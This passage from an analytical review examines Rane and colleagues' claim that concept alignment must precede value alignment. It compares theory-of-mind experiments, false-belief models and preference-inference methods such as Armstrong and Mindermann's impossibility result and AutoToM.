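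| Model | What it assumes | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The student may be wrong about the far spot | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | Walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | Observers weigh simple cues, such as movement toward a truck | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief is the counterpart of the reward-only model. Their correlations for desires are close, at 0.72 and 0.757, but TrueBelief's is based on 219 average ratings and the reward-only model's on four. The last rival model matters even more for the comparison because it tests whether people could be using a shortcut. It did about as well as the full model on beliefs but much worse on desires. Rane and colleagues included no such rival, so a rule as crude as "visited pink at least once" can still account for their results.

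In the food-truck data, people's ratings of desires hardly changed within each of seven broad types of scenario, and the full model did not predict the small differences that remained. The 219 desire ratings therefore amount to roughly 21, one for each of three trucks in each of seven types. The sample was also small and may not have been new. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) had already described an experiment with the same 78 original scenarios and the same mix of participants, 6 women and 11 men, with one man excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. Its analysis, limited to finished paths, gave correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Because the two papers may share a sample, their agreement on these numbers probably isn't a replication.

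The second experiment in the 2017 paper was larger, with 176 participants and 19 paths. Participants knew the student's order of preference and had to use his search to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91, against 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for the heuristic and 0.46 for NoCost. The researchers told participants that the student would keep searching until he found the best open cart, which was help comparable to that in the notch study. Help in the first experiment was more limited, with an introduction that explained the displays and shading that showed what the student could see at each step.

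Later studies have also used many scenarios and compared rival models. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) had 198 people watch a player search boxes for keys in 20 puzzles and rate statements about what the player believed. A model that inferred goals and beliefs together correlated with the ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a model that assumed the player's beliefs were true. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) used a two-option format closer to Rane and colleagues' true-or-false questions. In a preregistered experiment, participants either saw someone's first move with a set of blocks and chose which of two structures the person was building, or saw the finished structure and worked out the first move. The paper's model correlated with their choices at 0.88, significantly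 higher than any rival model.

### Overlooking what is in plain view

In the food truck experiments, the student is wrong about a parking spot hidden behind a building, whereas the notches in the mazes are visible to anyone who looks. In the 2017 model, the student notices everything in the line of sight. The 2011 model included a 10 percent chance of failing to notice something visible, a figure the researchers chose to fit the ratings. But that chance applied separately at each step, so the model could not easily explain someone who ignored every notch in three mazes.

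A closer precedent is *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which studied observers of people who plan badly. In its puzzles, a player wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The player thinks only a few steps ahead and judges distance as if the doors weren't there. In one puzzle, the player wastes a key on the first door to the red gem and then gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, participants recognized that the player wanted the red gem, though they could see that the player would never reach it. A standard model, which assumes that the player has planned the whole route, instead shifted its estimate toward the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key.

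This is nearly the same contrast as in the hard case, and the evidence for it is broader in some ways. The puzzles included 16 paths, and Alanqary and colleagues compared their model with versions that lacked one kind of mistake. Their model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87, though simpler models did slightly better on paths where the player had merely slipped. Participants had to answer comprehension questions, earned more money for accurate guesses, and could select several gems when they were unsure. The analysis included only 18 people, compared with Rane and colleagues' 100. Rane and colleagues cite the paper among work on human limitations but do not compare their results with its results.

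## Whether the results show that concepts must be aligned first

The study's title states that concept alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment. Rane and colleagues start from the idea that people act on construals, so their actions reflect what they think is possible as well as what they want. An observer who ignores this can infer the wrong values, as the reward-only model did in the hard case. Because construals are made of concepts, Rane and colleagues conclude that an AI system has to align its representation of a situation with a person's to align with that person's values.

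The abstract also makes a stronger claim, that concepts determine what a person "is even capable of valuing". The model leaves out this claim about values themselves, because overlooking notches doesn't change a walker's reward function. The experiments therefore bear only on whether concepts affect the evidence for someone's values.

The paper's conclusion is also weaker than its title. The conclusion is that without concept alignment "it may often be impossible to achieve value alignment", which leaves open whether values can often be aligned without aligning concepts first.

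### The broader case for shared concepts

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Concept Alignment*, a position paper with no experiments. They point out that people can share a word without sharing a concept. An Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian one both talk about "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian is explaining the paths of projectiles. The two might not agree on which scientific questions are worth pursuing.

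Rane, Bruna and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's existence or an undetached part of a rabbit, and nothing the speaker does can show which is meant. They infer that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't show that it means what people mean.

Their most persuasive examples are failures of AI systems. One image classifier learned to label images "wolf" when there was snow in the background. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because, as they describe it, the system had no concept of someone crossing a street away from a crosswalk. The instruction "don't hit pedestrians" protects only the people whom a system counts as pedestrians, so a car with exactly the right priorities could still apply them to the wrong set of objects. This is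 the best version of the argument for aligning concepts first, and it doesn't depend on inferring anything from behavior.

However, the maze study reverses the situation in the Uber and wolf examples. In those examples the AI system lacks a concept that people have, whereas in the mazes the observer has a complete map and the walker misses something. A closer test of the broader argument would give the observer a map on which the notches are solid, then show it a walker who cuts through them. The observer would see the walker pass through a wall and could not sensibly explain why.

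### Missing facts, lapses of attention and missing concepts

Calling a construal a set of concepts blurs some differences that matter in practice. Someone who doesn't know that a building is unlocked needs information, while someone who knows but isn't thinking about it needs a reminder. Neither may be enough for someone who lacks the relevant concept. Rane, Bruna and colleagues give a good example of this last problem from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. A young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child has seen everything relevant but still believes that the tall glass holds more, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

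The 2023 preprint lists several everyday cases in which an AI system should not mistake ignorance for preference, but the proceedings version omits the list. The table sorts these cases and the bike lane example, which appears in both versions.

| Example | What the person lacks | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not applying for federal financial support | A fact about eligibility | Tell them |
| Buying an expensive item when a cheaper one is available | A fact about what is on sale | Show them the other item |
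| Merging into a car in the blind spot | Sight of the car | A warning or a look over the shoulder |
| Leaving a surgical tool in a patient | Attention or memory | A count of the tools |
| Vaping without realizing the health risks | A fact about consequences | Explain the risks |
| Standing in a bike lane | Any of the three | Depends on the person |

Only the bike lane example could plausibly involve a missing concept, for instance if the person comes from a town without bike lanes. The teenager who vapes knows what vaping, smoking and lung damage are, but is wrong about how they are connected. Rane and colleagues write that vaping has the same health risks as smoking, which is disputed. If they are wrong, the observer is the one with the inaccurate picture. Their model excludes this possibility because it gives the observer the true transition function.

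A model of false beliefs would handle most of these cases. Evans and colleagues built one eight years before the proceedings version appeared. Their program describes a person by a utility function, a set of beliefs about the world, a level of noise and a tendency to give in to temptation, and infers all of these together. Its inference about the walker's tastes therefore depends on its inference about their beliefs. Walking past the closed noodle shop suggests a taste for noodles if the walker thought the shop was open, but is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed. The hard case has the same structure, with a notch in place of the shop.

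In Evans and colleagues' model, people update their beliefs after each observation, so false beliefs don't explain why someone standing beside a visible notch would fail to learn that it is open. Unlike value-guided construal, the model also doesn't predict which details people will overlook. But the joint model doesn't predict this either, so Rane and colleagues' results can't show that such predictions help.

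A false belief also differs from a missing concept in how far the mistake spreads. Someone who wrongly thinks that one building is locked will still cut through others, while someone who has never thought of cutting through buildings will walk around all of them. The simulated walkers behave like the second person, but this matters little to the result. If the walker in the toy version of the hard case had an even chance of missing the notches in each grid, independently of the other grids, the joint model's probability for pink would fall only from 91 percent to 85. Separate false beliefs about separate mazes would therefore produce nearly the same result as a missing concept. Rane and colleagues could have distinguished the two by asking the observers to predict the walker's route through a fourth grid.

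*Where Do You Think You're Going?* acknowledges the same ambiguity, noting that someone with perfect knowledge might still plan with a simplified model to save effort. It also cites a finding that people's judgments about projectiles are closer to an Aristotelian theory than to Newton's. The method treats even this conceptual error as just another wrong transition function.

### What has to come first

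The study's results contradict one possible meaning of "prerequisite", that an AI system has to get concepts right before it can get values right. In the scenario where the walker misses the notches and prefers yellow, the reward-only model gets the preference right despite being wrong about the construal.

The joint model doesn't support reading the word as an order of work, with concepts first and values afterwards, because it infers both at once and each inference depends on the other. In the toy version, an observer who knew the walker preferred pink would be 99.8 percent sure it had missed the notches. An observer who knew it preferred yellow would be only 53 percent sure, because such a walker would probably have made the same trips to yellow either way. One could equally argue from this model that value alignment is a prerequisite for concept alignment.

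The evidence on which order works better is mixed. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* reports that, in a simulated grid, estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first. This favors learning how people see the world before inferring what they want. However, the method estimated those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, so it already required some knowledge of values.

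"Align" is also ambiguous, since it could mean adopting a person's concepts or only representing them. The joint model represents the walker's construal without adopting it. A useful assistant should do the same, because one that shared Alice's picture of the city would also treat the bakery as unreachable. In the juice example, Rane, Bruna and colleagues suggest that an adult and a child might struggle to agree on a fair allocation, but both may want equal shares. An adult who understands the child's mistake can pour the juice into two identical glasses, and both will accept the result without either having to change how they think about volume.

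A user study in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* tested this kind of help. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and the program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the command that would take it there in the real one. Players succeeded more often with this help, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The program had to model the players' mistaken beliefs about the physics, but relying on those beliefs to fly would have crashed the lander.

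Rane and colleagues could reply that an observer needs the concept of a notch even to consider that someone missed one. That is true, and it supports a weaker version of their thesis, that an AI system needs concepts rich enough to describe how people see a situation, including what they get wrong, but doesn't need to see the situation the same way.

### When nobody lists the construals in advance

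The joint model has a handwritten list of construals. A system that watches people in ordinary life would have no such list, and there is a theoretical reason to think it couldn't infer one from behavior alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows what the person would do in every state, every possible reward function fits that behavior when combined with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behavior.

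Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't solve the problem here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the right explanation is that Alice wants the bakery and plans sensibly with an incomplete map. Reversing both parts gives an explanation in which she wants to avoid the bakery but plans in a way that makes her do the opposite of what would serve her. It predicts the same behavior, and the reversal barely lengthens the program. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which Alice wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are more complicated than these, but they leave this as a conjecture.

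They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot provide them. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

The joint model avoids the impossibility result by making the strong assumptions that every walker plans nearly optimally and has one of two pictures of the maze. Allowing more pictures can make it fail. Suppose, in the toy version, that a walker in any grid is equally likely to think that both goals are reachable, only pink is, or only yellow is. The trip to pink in the first grid could then mean that the walker thought yellow was blocked. The probability that the walker prefers pink falls to 35 percent, so the joint model makes the same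 mistake as the reward-only model. A better prior would tie the walker's beliefs to features of the maze, but Rane and colleagues chose the relevant feature by hand.

They accept this limitation, writing that real settings have "countless more features" and that a hard-coded model like theirs "would clearly be insufficient". They aimed to show a problem, not to offer the joint model as its solution. This is a fair defense of the simulation but a less effective one of the title, because showing that one wrong assumption can spoil an inference doesn't establish that aligning concepts is a workable fix.

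People can also reveal their preferences when their knowledge is incomplete. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and finds that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 percent apparently minds getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Their choices on days when rain or sunshine was certain would reveal much less. The analysis covers only single decisions, though, and Alice's errand is a series of them.

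### Inferring attention and planning in larger settings

Later work has made parts of the problem more realistic. Banerjee and colleagues, who showed that added rewards could not reproduce a driver's tendency to ignore ice, also tried to infer such tendencies directly. They simulated 1,000 drivers in a grid, each with its own biases toward noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each. Their method recovered the biases about ice and cones well. It recovered the bias about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the simulated drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their bias.

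If people mostly notice what matters to them, hard cases like Alice's, in which a mistake badly distorts an observer's view of the person's values, should be relatively rare.

Banerjee and colleagues then used ten real traffic scenes from a dataset recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They simulated 215 drivers, each of which attended to only one other vehicle on each drive, and recovered each driver's biases from 80 drives, or about 12 minutes of driving. The method assumed that the observer already knew the drivers' reward, and they leave the joint inference of rewards and attention to future work. Their experiments therefore complement the maze study but do not extend its main result.

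*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred both people's rewards and a mental limitation, how far ahead they plan, from their behavior. Letting the planning distance vary from moment to moment raised the share of actions the model predicted correctly from 54.9 to 64.7 percent when people crossed a street, and from 62.9 to 71.8 percent when they overtook on a highway. Better prediction doesn't prove that the inferred rewards are right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse version of Alice also predicts her behavior perfectly. In the mazes, by contrast, Rane and colleagues could check the inferred preferences because they had chosen each walker's preference themselves.

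### Letting a program choose what to model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for a handwritten list with *AutoToM*, a system that answers questions about people's mental states. A language model proposes possible goals, beliefs and observations for the person in a story or video, and estimates how probable each would make the person's actions. The system starts with a simple account and adds another kind of mental state if this makes the answer sufficiently more certain. Across five benchmarks it averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on, and 82.7 percent for a version in which the researchers specified what to model. The language models are old, but the comparison suggests that a program can choose what to model about as well as its designers can.

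However, the system's way of choosing between models could fail in the hard case. Zhang and colleagues score each model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for each additional mental state. In the toy version, the reward-only model is simpler than the joint model and slightly more certain of its answer (95 percent against 91), so the wrong model would score higher. The system might still avoid the error if the language model proposed a false belief at the start, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails to recognize that a mental state is relevant.

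### Asking instead of watching

An observer who can talk to Alice can separate ignorance from preference much more easily, by telling her about the unlocked building and seeing whether she switches to the bakery. Inference methods often don't allow for such a change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect decision makers, including Evans and colleagues' model, assumes that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time.

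*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a more general way for people and AI systems to resolve differences during a task. In its example, a client asks for a poster that will appeal more to a five-year-old. The client imagines bold shapes and less text, but the AI system produces bright colors and cartoons. Instead of repeatedly asking for new versions, the client could inspect which features the system associates with "appealing", add a missing one, or ask it to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a hallway. Subramonyam and colleagues applied the framework to problems that users had reported with three existing systems, but did not test whether it would have solved them.

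*Concept Alignment* proposes that alignment can stop once people and AI systems agree well enough for the task, which is more practical than requiring them to share concepts fully. A small difference over a safety requirement may matter, while a large difference in background associations may not. The paper also treats alignment as something that people adjust through conversation, which fits poorly with its claim that concepts must be aligned before any attempt to align values.

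The poster example makes it even harder to defend aligning concepts before values. In Subramonyam and colleagues' framework, a person's working concept of "appealing" includes which qualities they prefer and how much each one matters. Learning that the client cares more about readability than novelty clarifies the concept, but it also reveals what the client values.
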